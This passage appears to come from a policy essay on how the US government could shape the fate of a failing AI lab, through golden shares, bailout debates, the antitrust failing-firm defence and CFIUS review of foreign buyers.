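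In June 2025, President Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion, on condition that US Steel issue the government a golden share, a single share with veto rights. The government paid nothing for it. The share lets the government appoint one independent director and block certain decisions, including cuts to promised investment, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that US Steel also needs Trump's consent to close factories, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or transfer jobs abroad.

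US Steel's charter has stronger wording than anything known about Anthropic's Class T. It bars the company from taking these steps "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise" without consent, as quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*. The Avatex investors won their class vote with similar words. While Trump is president, consent must come from him or someone he names. He gave the job to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, in November 2025. When Trump is not president, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide, according to S&P Global.

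| | AIG, 2008 | Intel, 2025 | US Steel, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the government gave | An $85 billion loan | About $8.9 billion for new shares | Permission for a foreign takeover |
| What it received | 79.9% of the equity, plus interest and fees | 9.9% of the stock and a warrant | One share with veto rights |
| Power over the board | A new chief executive, then most of the shareholder votes | None | Appoints one director |
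| Power over business decisions | Through the loan terms and its majority | Very little | A veto over plant closures, moving jobs abroad and other listed steps |

The government has already used its power at US Steel. Within about three months of the deal, Trump stopped the company from closing a plant in Granite City, Illinois, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025).

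A golden share at Anthropic could leave the trust in place while taking some of the most important decisions away from the directors the trust elects. The government might want a veto over moving computing abroad, withdrawing a model that federal agencies used, or refusing military work. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted that it be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, so the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had depended on a federal loan at the time, its board would have found it much harder to refuse.

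### What officials and labs have said about a bailout

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" the financing of data centres. Within hours she wrote that the word had "muddied the point", according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. Sam Altman wrote in a post on 6 November that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He added that taxpayers "should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025).

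Altman also drew criticism the same week for having said, in an interview quoted by Common Dreams, that the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort" for AI. Altman explained that this meant responding to a catastrophe such as a huge cyberattack, not saving a company. But Altman had mentioned financial crises in the original answer, so critics had some reason to think it referred to company rescues.

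David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout on the day of Altman's post. He argued that the US had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed, according to Asianet Newsable's *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks* (2025). That is a good argument against rescuing a lab that fails because of its own mistakes, but it is weaker if investors lose confidence in the whole industry, since the other labs would be short of money too.

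Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted firmer promises. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, she pointed out that OpenAI had asked the administration for tax credits and loans. The White House did not reply, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). In January 2026 she asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not seek an open-ended bailout (Warren, 2026).

By summer, the debate had shifted from guarantees to government ownership. Trump said in June that a public stake in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", and Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that Altman had been promoting the idea to the administration for a year. People in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50%, paid in stock. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that in July Altman was suggesting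 that each leading lab give the government a 5% stake. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed one.

Trump told TIME in an interview published on 1 October that he would not nationalise the labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

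A donated stake would bring a lab no cash, but it could make a later rescue more likely. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to want the labs to grow. The same government might also have to decide whether a lab should delay a profitable model.

In November 2026, opponents of a bailout tried to rule one out in advance. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, urged Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). On 23 November, the California senator Schiff (2026) wrote in *No AI company is too big to fail* that Congress should make clear that taxpayers would not rescue AI companies or their investors. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the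 AI Crash*, also opposes bailouts, but wants the public to receive something in return, such as equity, if the government does provide relief. Ramzanali also wants Congress to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, which would keep the chips in use but would not necessarily save any lab.

None of these statements would bind the officials in charge during a crisis. In 2008 the government let Lehman fail, then rescued AIG a day later because it feared that AIG's bankruptcy would harm other financial institutions. A lab's best argument for help might likewise be that its failure would harm lenders, suppliers and the federal agencies that use its models, and keeping its mission would add little to that argument.

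### When a competitor wants to buy

Even if the government refused to fund a rescue, it could decide who else was allowed to fund one. Several of the companies rich enough to buy Anthropic or OpenAI, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, also compete with them. The Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. A buyer could try the failing-firm defence, which allows an otherwise illegal merger if the company for sale would soon have left the market anyway.

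The Supreme Court explained the defence in 1969 in *Citizen Publishing v. United States*, a case about two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona. It rejected the defence because the weaker paper's owners had neither planned to close it nor tried to sell it to anyone else. Merger guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2023 set out three conditions:

- The company faces a grave probability of business failure.
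- Its chances of reorganising successfully are dim or nonexistent.
- It has tried in good faith to find another buyer that would keep its assets in the market and do less harm to competition, and has failed.

A lab with heavy losses would not meet the first condition if investors were still willing to fund it. The condition on reorganising could be even harder to meet. A lab whose main problem was the cost of its computing contracts might use chapter 11 to reject them and keep operating, and the agencies could argue that it should try this before selling to a rival.

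The search for another buyer could also rule out the highest bid. Suppose a failing lab's assets would fetch $60 billion from buyers outside the AI market. Google offers $200 billion for the business, and an investment fund that owns no other AI company offers $90 billion. Under the guidelines, any offer above the $60 billion liquidation value counts as a reasonable alternative, so the fund's bid would defeat Google's failing-firm defence. This would be true even if Google had promised to keep the lab's safety committee and the fund planned to close it.

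A rival that could not meet these conditions might prefer a licence-and-hire deal, which is harder for competition authorities to stop. Time would also be a problem for a full purchase. The usual 30-day wait falls to 15 days for a free-and-clear sale in bankruptcy, but the agencies can extend it by asking for more information.

### When the buyer is foreign

A foreign buyer with no competing AI business might satisfy the competition authorities but would face a separate review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, examines deals that could give a foreign owner control of an American business. It can also examine smaller investments that give the investor a board seat or access to sensitive technology. The committee can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell what it has bought.

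A CFIUS review can take 45 days, followed by a 45-day investigation and 15 days for the president to decide. A lab with three months of cash could not wait the full 105 days, although CFIUS clears many deals sooner. A seller in a hurry might therefore accept a lower offer from an American buyer.

Bankruptcy does not remove the need for government approval. The battery maker A123 Systems, which had received federal grants, filed for chapter 11 in October 2012. Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts company, won the auction with a bid of about $257 million. A123 sold its military business separately to an American company, and CFIUS cleared the Wanxiang purchase in January 2013. A lab would be harder to split up, because office workers and intelligence agencies may use the same model.

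A foreign bank can usually lend to an American company without a CFIUS review, but taking control of the company after a default can trigger one. If a lab defaulted on a foreign loan secured by its model weights, the lender might have to find an American buyer for them.

CFIUS could impose conditions that serve part of a lab's mission, such as strict limits on who could copy its weights. It could also give the government a lasting role in the company. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* explains that US Steel's golden share came from a national security agreement that followed a CFIUS review.

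| Possible buyer | Competition review | Foreign investment review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large American AI company | Difficult, and may need the failing-firm defence | None |
| Foreign AI company | Difficult if it competes in the US market | Yes, with a risk of conditions or a block |
| Foreign investment fund | Easier if it owns no competitor | Yes, if it gains control or sensitive access |
| American investor or company outside AI | Usually easier | None |

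Regulators could find it easiest to approve a buyer that had never run a frontier AI lab. The competition agencies would ask how the sale would affect prices, quality and innovation, and CFIUS would ask whether a foreign owner could threaten national security. Neither would compare how long each bidder would test a dangerous model before releasing it. If the bidders offering $200 billion and $170 billion for the solvent lab were both American and neither competed with it, both would probably pass. The lab's board and whoever had a vote on the sale would still choose between a higher price and stronger safety promises.
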